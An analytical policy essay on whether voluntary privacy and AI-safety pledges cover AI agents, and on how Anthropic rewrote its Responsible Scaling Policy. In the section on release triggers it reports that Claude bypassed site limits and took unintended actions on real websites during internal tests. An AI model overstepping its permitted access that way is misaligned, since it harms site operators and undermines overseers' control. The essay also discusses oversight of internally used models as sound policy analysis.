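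The group also argued about default settings. In 2012 Microsoft announced that the next version of Internet Explorer would send the signal unless the user turned it off. Advertisers said they should not have to obey a choice the user had never made. They had a point, since the signal was supposed to express a preference, but they also stood to lose a lot of data if most browsers sent it.

The DAA left the working group in September 2013, and most websites continued to ignore the signal. The W3C closed the group in January 2019, before the standard was finished, because too few companies had adopted it. Apple then removed the setting from its Safari browser, partly because websites could use the setting to help tell one browser from another.

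Do Not Track was designed to work with any tracking method, so changes in those methods did not cause its failure. In the coverage formula given earlier, its text would have covered nearly all of the relevant activity, but the signatories' share was close to zero.

### Global Privacy Control

Global Privacy Control is a similar signal that some state laws require companies to obey. A browser or extension sends it to every website a person visits, as a request not to sell or share the person's data and, in some states, not to use the data for targeted advertising.

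In mid-2025, five states required companies to honour such signals: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Texas and Montana. Delaware and Oregon were due to follow in 2026. The requirement applies to every business covered by these laws, whether or not it belongs to a trade body, which addresses the problem of non-members that the FTC raised in 2000.

The legal duty has not made every business comply. In September 2025, the attorneys general of California, Colorado and Connecticut and California's privacy agency began investigating businesses that appeared to be ignoring the signal, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Announces Joint Investigative Privacy Sweep* (2025). The states could investigate because the law required businesses to honor the signal, whereas a company that ignored Do Not Track had usually broken no promise or law.

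The NAI, whose executive director had taken part in the Do Not Track talks, now offers its own browser extension that sends the newer signal. It remains concerned about defaults, and when California enacted a law requiring browsers to include an opt-out setting from 2027, it warned that the signals might not reflect what users intended.

Global Privacy Control may also lose coverage eventually, because only browsers send the signal, though it does not depend on any one tracking method. If people spend more time in phone apps or watching internet television, it will cover a smaller share of tracking unless the makers of those products add a similar signal.

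### The Student Privacy Pledge

In 2014 the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, and the Software and Information Industry Association, a trade group, wrote a pledge for companies that sell technology to schools. Signatories made about a dozen promises on how they would collect, use and share students' data. Nearly 500 companies signed over the next decade.

The Future of Privacy Forum began updating the Student Privacy Pledge after nearly five years. The 2020 version covered more kinds of data and required companies to design privacy and security into their products. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Ferrari (2021) argued in *FPF's 2020 Student Privacy Pledge* that both versions had loopholes and so gave schools and parents false assurance.

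The Future of Privacy Forum retired its student privacy pledge on 25 April 2025, in response to what it called the "changing technological and policy landscape". In *Student Privacy Pledge* (2025), the Forum wrote mostly about policy. More than 40 states had passed student privacy laws since 2014, many of which went beyond the pledge and applied to companies that had never signed it. The Forum mentioned AI only as one of several growing concerns for companies and schools, along with cybersecurity and data breaches.

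John Verdi, the Forum's senior vice president for policy, was more direct. He told the education news site EdSurge that the pledge had not been written for the fast-moving problems that AI raises, and that it made more sense to design an approach to AI from the beginning (Mollenkamp, 2025, *Edtech's 'Privacy Pledge' Is Going Away*).

The Forum cited AI as a secondary reason, and it is not clear that AI had reduced the pledge's coverage. A promise about sharing students' data still applies when the company feeds the data to an AI model. AI does raise questions outside the intended scope of a privacy pledge, such as whether a tool's judgement of a student is accurate. The Forum could have tried to cover these in another update, as it had added new kinds of data in 2020, but it had less reason to with so many state laws in force.

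The laws have gaps too. Clarence Okoh, a lawyer at Georgetown University's Center on Privacy and Technology, told EdSurge that none of the states' recent frameworks on AI in schools mentioned police use of the technology to monitor and discipline students.

GoGuardian, which sells software for monitoring students, said it would keep to the pledge's requirements and only remove references to the pledge from its website. According to the Forum, former signatories remain legally bound by the pledge for data they collected while signed up. For data collected since, schools and parents have to rely on state and federal law and the school's contract with the company.

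## Do the AI pledges of 2023 and 2024 cover models that act as agents?

The two main sets of joint pledges that AI companies made in 2023 and 2024 both partly cover agents. The 2023 White House pledges list tool use among the risks to test, but the duty to test begins only when a company releases a new model to the public. The 2024 Seoul pledges apply earlier in a model's life. However, they concentrate on severe risks, and each company mostly decides for itself which risks are too severe to accept.

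### What the companies promised

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first pledge in July 2023. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists its eight commitments. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce, joined that September under a slightly different text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023). Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024.

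The second pledge is the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which sixteen companies accepted in May 2024. Nine of them had also signed at the White House. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep its risks below those thresholds.

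Red-teaming, one of the duties, means attacking a system on purpose to find out how it could cause harm. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them has the model.

| Duty | Applies to | Trigger | What could show compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House: red-teaming | Models or systems | Major public release of a new model | An account of the tests in a public report |
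| White House: share information on risks | No particular model | None, applies from signing | Membership of a forum |
| White House: protect unreleased weights | Models | The weights exist | Nothing the company has to publish |
| White House: reward outsiders who report flaws | Systems | None stated | A bounty programme |
| White House: mark AI-made sound and images | Publicly available systems | The company has developed a marking system | A tool that recognises the company's content |
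| White House: report capabilities and limits | Models or systems | Significant public release of a new model | The report itself |
| Seoul: assess risks | Models or systems | The whole life cycle, including before deployment | The company's account of its assessments |
| Seoul: keep severe risks below thresholds | Models or systems | A threshold the company sets | Thresholds clear enough to check |
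| Seoul: explain all this publicly | Models or systems | None stated | The framework and its updates |

The other two White House commitments are to study AI's risks to society and to build AI that helps with problems such as climate change. Both are too general to provide much guidance on agents.

Both pledges bind only the companies that signed, and neither assigns an outside body to check on them. The Federal Trade Commission might act on a broken promise, and the law firm Kelley Drye thought the promise to test was definite enough for that. But the agency could hardly accuse a company of failing to test a model before release if the model is still unreleased.

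The White House commitments also have an uncertain end date. The companies said they intended the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", but did not say who would decide when that had happened. State and EU laws now cover some of the same issues, so a signatory could argue that part of its promise has already lapsed.

### Tool use was on the list in 2023

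The White House pledge already covers some risks from agents, so it has not simply gone out of date. Its list of five areas for red-teaming includes "system interaction and tool use, including the capacity to control physical systems", as well as whether a model can make copies of itself. Both items concern what a model might do rather than what it might tell someone.

This took little foresight from the drafters, because researchers had already shown that a system running on GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, could plan and carry out complex scientific experiments, some of which involved making chemical weapons. Caleb Withers, a researcher at the think tank CNAS, cited this work when welcoming the commitments (2023). Most products on sale in July 2023 were chatbots, but people in the field knew that the same models could run tools.

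The AI companies anticipated tool use, much as the carmakers' associations had anticipated wireless data. The companies included tool use in their pledges, at least as something to test, whereas the carmakers' associations had excluded most wireless data from their agreement.

The commitment on tool use is vague. A company has to "give significant attention" to it, but the text doesn't say which tests to run or what result would be bad enough to delay a release. A company could spend a week or a year on it and comply either way. This weakness was there from the start and didn't result from later changes in the technology.

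The September text softened the duty a little by applying it to each risk only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". Tool use is obviously relevant to a product sold as an agent. But a company could decide that a model it sells for conversation doesn't need testing with tools, and a customer could then connect that model to a browser and an email account.

A larger gap is that the duty to red-team applies to major public releases of "new models", and a company can release an agent without releasing a new model. An agent consists of a model and the software that lets it use tools, and the company can change the software while keeping the model. Suppose a company tests a chat model properly, launches it in January and publishes a report. In June it gives the same model control of the user's browser and sells the result as an agent. The June product may well be riskier,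 since it can buy things and delete files, but the model is the same one the company released in January.

A company acting in good faith would probably test the June product anyway, and the commitment's heading refers to "models or systems". But a less careful company could easily use the more specific sentence about releases to justify skipping the tests. If a different company adds the tools, it is also unclear who should test the product. The developer tested its model in January, and the firm that built the agent may never have signed a pledge.

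The Seoul text covers this case better, although it mentions neither agents nor tools. Its signatories promise to assess risks before deploying a "model or system", and the browser agent is a new system. They also have to consider the context in which people will use it and foreseeable misuse. A developer can foresee that customers will give its model tools.

But the Seoul thresholds cover severe risks, and much of what can go wrong with an agent is less serious. An agent that books the wrong flight or fills in a stranger's form is a nuisance, and even thousands of such errors may not come near a threshold that a company wrote with biological weapons in mind. The Seoul text repeats the main White House promises as current best practice, but it limits red-teaming to "severe and novel threats" and leaves out the list that included tool use.

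### Which models count as frontier models

Both pledges define the models they cover by comparison with other models, so neither is limited to GPT-4 and its contemporaries. An agreement with that limit would be nearly useless by now. The pledges use different comparisons and leave out different models.

The July 2023 scope clause covers generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and lists GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 among its examples of that frontier. "Current" could mean July 2023 or the date on which a company finishes a new model. If it means July 2023, the clause covers nearly everything a leading company now makes. If the date moves, the clause covers a new model only when it is more powerful than every model already released, and a company in second place could release models for years without having to test them under the pledge.

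The September text compares a new model with the same company's best earlier model. That suited the companies joining then, several of which were not trying to outdo GPT-4. The Seoul text defines frontier AI as general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", so its threshold rises as those models improve.

To illustrate the difference, suppose company A's best model is the strongest released model in the world and scores 100 on some overall measure of capability. Company B's best model scores 95, and GPT-4 scores 40.

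| New model | July text, fixed at 2023 | July text, moving | September text, moving | Seoul text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's new flagship (98) | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Unclear |
| B's small, cheap model for agents (80) | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Probably not covered |
| A's unreleased model (120) | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |

The cheap model is the awkward case. An agent may call its model hundreds of times to finish one task, so customers have good reason to choose an inexpensive one, and a less capable model can still delete the wrong folder. Yet on every reading except the first, B has little or no obligation for the cheap model.

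The drafters had a fair reason to leave out weaker models. If a company's strongest model can't help someone make a weapon, its weaker models probably can't either, and testing them too would waste effort. That reasoning works for dangerous abilities but less well for reliability, because a weaker model may be more likely to misunderstand an instruction and act on the misunderstanding.

### An unreleased model at work inside its developer

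Anthropic, which signed both pledges, provides a real case for comparing them. In August 2026 it disclosed an unreleased model that it called Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), this model appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, the company's top model. Anthropic said that it used both models "heavily" for coding, agentic work and producing data, and that it had no plans to release Model 2. For simplicity, this example assumes that Model 2 was also stronger than anything Anthropic's rivals had released, so that it falls within every version of the scope clause.

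Under the White House text, Anthropic would not yet have to red-team Model 2 for anything, including tool use, or publish a report, because both duties begin only with a major public release. Anthropic doesn't plan to release the model, so these duties may never take effect. The promise to mark sound and images doesn't apply either, because it covers only publicly available systems.

Three of the White House duties don't wait for a release, but they do little here:

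- Anthropic has to protect Model 2's weights now. The text says this is to reduce the risk of "unsanctioned release", meaning theft or a leak. It says nothing about what the model may do when the company's own staff run it. (An insider threat programme could in principle watch an agent as well as an employee, but the drafters were presumably thinking of employees.)
- The promise to reward outsiders for finding flaws covers "systems within scope" and says nothing about release, but outsiders can't search for flaws in a system they can't use.
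- Anthropic has to take part in a forum where companies share information on dangerous capabilities. It could do that without ever mentioning Model 2.

The Seoul text applies to much more of this. Whether or not it sells Model 2, Anthropic has to assess the model's risks "across the AI lifecycle", compare them with its thresholds and stop developing the model if it can't keep the risks low enough.

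The timing is still vague, because signatories have to assess a model before deploying it but the text does not define deployment. If deployment includes letting staff use a model as an agent, the company has to assess the model first. If it means only offering the model to customers, the general duty still applies to staff use, but the company can choose when to carry it out. The text requires assessment before and during training only "as appropriate".

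The public may also learn little, because a Seoul signatory can withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or if its commercial sensitivity is disproportionate to the benefit of publishing it. The signatory should still share more detail with trusted parties such as its home government, again "as appropriate".

Anthropic did more than the White House text required. Its *Risk Report* (2026) covers unreleased models and describes how the company reviews a model before internal use and monitors that use afterwards. Anthropic publishes such a report every three to six months because its own safety policy calls for it, whereas its system cards, which describe a model's tests, come out with each release. A duty to report on a regular schedule can therefore cover a model like Model 2, which a duty to report at release would miss.

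Even so, such a model is getting harder to assess. Anthropic wrote in the August report that its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", and that it was less confident in its assessment than before. This is also a problem for the Seoul commitments, because their thresholds are only useful if someone can tell how close a model is to them.

### Is release still the right trigger?

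There is a good case for tying duties to release. A release has a public date, so everyone can see whether the report came out on time. It also gives millions of people access to the model, and some of them will try to misuse it. Anthropic told Axios that it trains and evaluates many exploratory versions that it never intends to release, and full external red-teaming of every one would cost a lot for little benefit.

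The trigger also suited the chatbots of 2023. An unreleased chatbot can do little except produce text for the employees using it. The main danger is theft, which the companies had promised to guard against.

An unreleased agent can do harm even if no one steals it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude, during tests and ordinary work inside the company, did things it should not have done on real websites, some of which belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact of the cases it found to be minimal, but afterwards it cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

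A promise to test a model before release relies on the testing itself being safe. Testing a chatbot was nearly safe, because only the tester saw its bad answers. When a company tests an agent on the live internet, some of the risk falls on the people who run the websites it visits, who are part of the public the pledge was supposed to protect.

A model is misaligned when it pursues something its developers did not intend. Anthropic argues in its risk report that known forms of misalignment are more likely to cause catastrophic harm when its models are used within the company than when outside customers use them. If that is right, the White House trigger does not cover the riskier setting for misalignment. It is still a sensible trigger for misuse, since criminals and careless customers mostly get access when a model goes on sale.

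The gap may be growing. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report, draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said that both companies had models far more powerful than those they had released, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The sources are anonymous, and some may want to slow their employers down. But Anthropic did not dispute the general point about internal models. Its spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and OpenAI said it had new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

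This means that a company that holds back a model because it seems too dangerous also avoids the White House duties to red-team the model and report on it. The company would then have promised the least about its most worrying models.

Whether this amounts to decay depends, as it did for the carmakers, on what the pledge was for. The introduction to the White House text says that companies must make sure "their products are safe before introducing them to the public". If the pledge is about products, it never covered internal use, and its coverage has hardly changed. But the introduction also mentions safeguarding national security, and the red-teaming list includes self-replication, which would be just as alarming in a model that was never sold. For the dangers at the top of the list, it seems somewhat more natural to read the pledge as aimed at the dangers themselves, whether or not a model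 is released. On that reading the pledge has lost coverage, although the words "public releases" were there from the beginning and only became a serious limit when companies began to give unreleased models real work.

Measuring the loss would require knowing what share of frontier models' work happened inside the companies in 2023 and what share happens there now.

### Did the signatories keep their promises?

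The most careful check on the White House pledge measures whether companies comply with it, not whether it covers agents. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the pledge's own wording. For example, one indicator is whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats, and another is whether it reports its models' limitations.

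For each of the 16 signatories, the researchers searched the company's own publications up to the end of 2024, by hand and with an AI search tool. They gave a company a point for an indicator only if they found enough public evidence that it had done what it promised. They did not count leaks or press reports.

Wang and colleagues report an average score of 54%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only about five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. Companies that signed early also tended to score higher.

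The companies did worst on securing their model weights, with an average of 17%. The 16 companies together earned about 8 of a possible 48 points on the three indicators for this, and 11 of them earned none.

A company can score zero and still have kept its promise. The companies promised to report publicly on their models, but not to publish evidence that they kept their other commitments, and a company may have good reasons for not describing its security in detail. Some signatories do little model development, so they have few weights to protect. Compliance could therefore be better than the scores suggest, but it could also be worse in places because the study relies on the companies' own descriptions.

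The scores contain very little information about agents. Only one of the 30 indicators covers the range of risks a company tests for, and tool use is one of five items in that range. Readers therefore can't tell from OpenAI's score of 83% whether, or how well, it tested its models' use of tools. The cut-off date also limits the scores, because companies have used agents much more widely since the end of 2024.

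The study also does not measure which models the pledges cover. A company could earn every point by testing and reporting on each model it releases, even if it used its strongest model internally and had no duty to test it.

Protecting unreleased weights is the only White House duty that clearly requires a company to do something about a particular model before release. Wang and colleagues found the least public evidence for this duty, so even where the pledge covers a model like Model 2, outsiders can't easily tell whether the company is keeping it.

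Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges say exactly what counts as fulfilment and that companies report on what they have done, perhaps six months after signing. They also recommend fitting each company's duties to its role. This would help with agents in particular, because one company often makes the model and another adds the tools.

### Which developers have signed

Three years after the White House pledge, most of the leading American companies are still signatories. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed both pledges. Elon Musk's xAI and the French company Mistral signed only the Seoul pledge.

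Chinese developers are the main group missing from the pledges. None signed at the White House, and AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the Seoul text, lists only one as a signatory, Zhipu.ai. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not on that list, although the UK government had added further organisations by February 2025.

This affects agents because all three of those companies have released models whose weights anyone can download. A firm in any country can add tools to one of these models and sell the result as an agent, even if neither the firm nor the model's developer has promised anything.

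Technological change explains only part of this. A Chinese company was unlikely to sign a pledge at the White House in 2023, whatever the technology. But several of the absent companies have become much stronger competitors since then, so the signatories' share of advanced models has probably fallen even though hardly any of them have left.

### Pledges since Seoul

Later agreements have not obviously closed the gap. More than 80 countries initially signed the declaration from the February 2026 summit in New Delhi. By June, 91 countries and international organisations had endorsed it, including the United States and China, according to Sina's *《AI影响峰会宣言》签署* (2026). The declaration has far wider support than either company pledge, but it is a statement by governments, so it does not commit any developer to test an agent.

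On 29 September 2026, several heads of AI companies met President Trump in Washington, and six executives signed a new voluntary accord on what the administration calls "super intelligence", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* (2026). Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI were among the companies that signed, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, and the White House was considering whether to make the terms binding.

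The accord centers on oversight of the company. IANS's *Tech giants unite on safeguards for super intelligence* (2026) lists internal risk reviews, outside audits and supervision by the board. Such oversight could suit agents better than a duty to test each new release, because an auditor who examines how a company controls its AI systems can ask about the ones the company uses itself. The auditor might also notice when a company has added tools to an old model.

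But the accord asks each company to set its own controls and then submit them to internal and independent review, according to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* (2026). If a company's controls apply only once a product goes on sale, an auditor can confirm that the company follows them perfectly even though they don't cover its internal agents.

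## How have AI companies rewritten their own safety policies, and why?

The Seoul commitments left each company to set its own thresholds, so most of the detail is in the companies' frontier safety policies. If Hacker's account of drift applies here, companies will probably revise these policies openly instead of letting them go out of date. The danger is that the revisions will weaken the policies.

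By the end of 2026 Anthropic had revised its policy eight times. OpenAI had revised its own once and announced a second rewrite.

### Anthropic's nine versions

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to add stricter safeguards against misuse and theft if a model became able to do something dangerous, such as helping to make a biological weapon. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it did not yet know what safeguards such powerful models would require.

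The dates in the table come from the changelog at the end of Anthropic's policy. "AI R&D" means research and development on AI itself. The last column is a judgement about the text alone, and a weaker text may still be sensible.

| Version | In force from | Days since the last | Main changes | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | – | First version | – |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | 392 | Adds an AI R&D threshold and outside advice; allows six months between full tests instead of three; replaces specific test methods with general aims | Mixed |
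| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | 167 | Adds a threshold for helping state weapons programmes; splits the AI R&D threshold in two; drops a promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Mixed |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | 44 | Excludes more kinds of insider from the ASL-3 security standard | Weaker |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | 286 | Drops the pause commitment; adds Risk Reports and a roadmap | Weaker on safeguards, stronger on disclosure |
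| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | 37 | Defines the AI R&D threshold more precisely; states that Anthropic may pause in other cases too | Mostly clarifying |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | 27 | Lets the company's oversight trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Stronger |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | 27 | Revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Probably clarifying |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | 43 | Narrows the AI R&D threshold; gives fewer staff the unredacted reports; requires Anthropic to disclose that it has made redactions | Mixed |

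A company that writes its own rules can revise them quickly. The first revision took about thirteen months, but the four that followed version 3.0 took 134 days in total. The Network Advertising Initiative, which consulted its members before making changes, once left its code unchanged for eight years.

Anthropic has revised its safety policy eight times, but only version 3.2 is plainly stronger than the one before it. The two largest rewrites, 2.0 and 3.0, each weakened the policy in some way. Five of the revisions changed the AI R&D threshold, which Anthropic said in July 2026 had "proven difficult to operationalize".

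### Looser tests and a narrower security standard

Under version 1.0, Anthropic had to run its full set of tests at least every three months. Version 2.0 allowed six, unless a model's effective compute had grown fourfold, in which case the tests came due sooner. (Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method.)

Anthropic explained the change by saying that a three-month deadline made its teams test often instead of testing well. It had also recently missed a deadline. In its review of the policy's first year, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest round of tests three days late and had replaced some of the tests named in the policy without updating the policy. It also disclosed that some tests had left out basic ways of drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step, and that the tests in one area had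 not been designed to show the sixfold safety margin the policy mentioned.

The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, which is plausible for the three-day delay. Still, in three of the four cases it responded at least partly by changing the rule. In the fourth case, which involved weak testing techniques, it began tracking the gaps instead.

The longer interval between full tests may matter more for agents than it did for chatbots, because a company can make a model much better at using tools after its main training without adding much computing power. The timing of the next test then depends on the interval, which version 2.0 doubled.

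Anthropic explicitly cited advancing technology as a reason for some of the other changes in 2.0. It removed instructions such as how much computing power to spend on drawing out a model's abilities, because "specific methodologies may become outdated when new research developments are introduced". It replaced them with a general duty to try as hard in its tests as a likely attacker would. That wording should stay relevant for longer, but outsiders will find it harder to judge whether the company has complied.

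Anthropic also changed its mind about how dangerous some abilities were. Under version 1.0, a model that could copy itself and survive on its own would have triggered the stricter ASL-3 safeguards. Under version 2.0, the same ability led only to more tests, because Anthropic no longer thought the level it had first chosen called for ASL-3. Correcting a threshold that was wrong from the start isn't decay, but outsiders can't easily tell such a correction from a change made for convenience.

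In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each AI Safety Level (ASL) by the time it had built models at the level below. It explained, reasonably, that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat groups. In May it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which is meant to stop people from stealing a model's weights. The standard already didn't require protection against the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Version 2.2 of the policy extended that exception to all sophisticated insiders and any insider a state had compromised.

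Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level was large numbers of people getting weapons advice from an unguarded model. It considered this more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats a model's safeguards across many questions, than through theft by an insider. The argument is sound, but it doesn't address the timing. Anthropic made the standard easier to meet in the same month that it put the ASL-3 safeguards into force and had to comply with them.

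### What replaced the pause commitment

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safeguards could not keep up with its models. Scaling means training more powerful models. Anthropic kept a similar promise in versions 2.0 to 2.2 and removed it in version 3.0.

The promise always had an exception. According to GovAI, a footnote in version 1.0 let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a catastrophe that Anthropic's AI could help to stop. Version 2.0 made the exception much wider, saying that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to admit how dangerous AI, including its own, had become and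 press the US government to act.

Version 3.0 reversed the default. Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, but each promise applies only if Anthropic has good evidence about its rivals. The table compares the two approaches for a model that has passed the AI R&D threshold.

| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | Versions 2.0 to 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| None is close to building such a model | Safeguards first, or pause | Delay until there is a strong argument that the risk is contained |
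| All those close to it have strong safeguards | Safeguards first, or pause | Match their safeguards, or delay |
| One is going ahead without equivalent safeguards | May lower its own, but must say so and lobby the government | No duty to delay, but must explain itself in a Risk Report |
| It can't tell | Safeguards first, or pause | No duty to delay |

The last row is probably the usual case. Anthropic concedes in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Companies keep their strongest models and security arrangements secret, so a promise that depends on "clear evidence" about rivals may seldom take effect.

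The AI R&D threshold is also very high. It is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the speed would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

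In version 3.4, Anthropic decided that this threshold would not be met if AI tools sped research up enormously while something else, such as a chip shortage, slowed it down by the same amount, leaving the overall pace of progress unchanged. It argues that the trend would then be likely to continue rather than accelerate out of control. However, this means a company could hand nearly all its research to AI agents and still remain below the threshold.

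Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the pause commitment with two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for the company's safety work. Anthropic will publicly grade its progress on these goals but does not treat them as hard commitments. A Risk Report explains how dangerous the company's models are, what it is doing about that, and why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. If the justification relies heavily on rivals being just as dangerous, the board and the oversight trust must both approve the report.

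Risk Reports cover more than most earlier promises by AI companies. They must include a model used only by Anthropic's staff if it could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway AI research than the models in earlier reports. That includes, at a minimum, any model doing large-scale research without human direction. If Anthropic finds between reports that it has such a model, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The chat models of 2023 could not have done a laboratory's research overnight, so this part of the revision brought the policy up to date with the technology.

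The policy therefore covers more than it used to but requires less. Version 3.0 would score as an improvement under the coverage formula given earlier, which measures only whether an activity falls within the text, but someone who wanted Anthropic to stop before building a dangerous model would not consider it an improvement.

Version 3.0 also narrowed the list of dangers. GovAI notes that it dropped nuclear and radiological weapons and all references to cyberattacks. Earlier versions had kept cyberattacks under assessment without setting a formal threshold. Anthropic gave no explanation, though it may have concluded that these risks were unlikely to be catastrophic. Less than six months later, OpenAI halted part of its work because of a model's skill at cyberattacks.

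### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic gave three main reasons for the rewrite, and the change from chatbots to agents was not one of them.

Anthropic had found that its thresholds were ambiguous. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low. But passing these tests doesn't prove that a model would help a novice in a real laboratory. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out. The results were also ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The company had hoped that a crossed threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but being unable to rule out a risk turned out to be a weak argument for action.

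Governments had also done less than Anthropic expected. California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish safety frameworks, but the company saw little progress at the US federal level, where politicians had shifted their focus to competitiveness and growth.

Some of the later safeguards also looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. SL5, the highest of the think tank RAND's security levels for model weights, is meant to stop the most capable state hackers. RAND considers it "currently not possible" without help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its own higher safety levels, ASL-4 and ASL-5, to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

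All three rest on an argument about competition. If Anthropic stopped while less careful developers carried on, those developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The company says this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for.

According to GovAI, another reason Anthropic rewrote its policy was that declaring a model had crossed a threshold could oblige the company to spend heavily or even to pause, which gave it an incentive to find that no model had crossed one. This is a serious flaw in any policy where the same company runs the test and bears the consequences, and it would apply to OpenAI's framework as well.

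Anthropic's old policy had a threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of one of the company's junior researchers. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross that threshold, but added that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Fourteen days later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold and kept only the much higher one.

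That looks a little worse than it is. If a model had crossed the old threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. The company had already decided to write reports on that risk for every new model clearly stronger than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not it crossed the threshold, and it published one for Opus 4.6 that same day. Anthropic therefore kept doing much of the work but was no longer obliged to do it.

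### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Anthropic defends itself by saying it always meant the policy to be a living document. Its board could change the text at any time, and the exception for reckless rivals had been there in some form since 2023. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, also argues that a company can't yet know enough to make binding promises wisely, and may commit itself to something that helps nobody.

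Critics reply that hardly anyone read the policy that way, and that Anthropic's own staff had encouraged people not to. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi quotes an online exchange in which someone complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a senior employee, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the person complaining had evidently not read the policy. He pointed to the sentence about pausing, and to a promise that by the time the company reached ASL-3, it would set conditions for halting after that level. This appears to be the promise that version 2.1 dropped some weeks before ASL-3 came into force.

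Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Odysseus, so that it could not abandon its commitments later. Hubinger later argued that the old policy clearly stated the company's limits but did not promise that they would never change.

The texts partly support both sides. The exception was real, but in version 1.0 it covered only an extreme emergency, and the summary of version 2.2 contained an unqualified commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The right to amend is a weaker defence. If a company may withdraw a promise whenever keeping it becomes burdensome, the promise is mostly a forecast of what the company will do, and Anthropic let people believe its promise was firmer than that.

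The critics object that people trusted Anthropic's promise and made decisions based on it, and that the next promise will be worth less. Most of them don't think the company should have kept the old policy. Habryka calls it unworkable and thinks dropping it was right, but insists that people should hold Anthropic to account for having made the promise. The blogger thezvi agrees that announcing the change early was better than quietly breaking the rule just before a release.

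Two GovAI researchers initially disliked version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy but came to view it more favourably. They still think that dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. But they had never thought a pause likely, and they compare the new policy with what Anthropic would realistically have done under the old one. Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, or it could have invoked the old policy's exception, which would have tempted it to play down its own contribution to the danger. They prefer a third option, in which Anthropic admits the problem and offers more transparency.

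The authors approve with reservations. Anthropic sets its own goals, grades its own progress and chooses what to redact. Version 3.0 of its policy required an outside review only when a report both covered a model past the AI R&D threshold and left out important information. Since version 3.2, Anthropic must also arrange a review whenever its oversight trust asks for one. The authors also worried that other companies would copy the weaker promises without the reports. By then, eleven other companies had adopted frameworks like Anthropic's.

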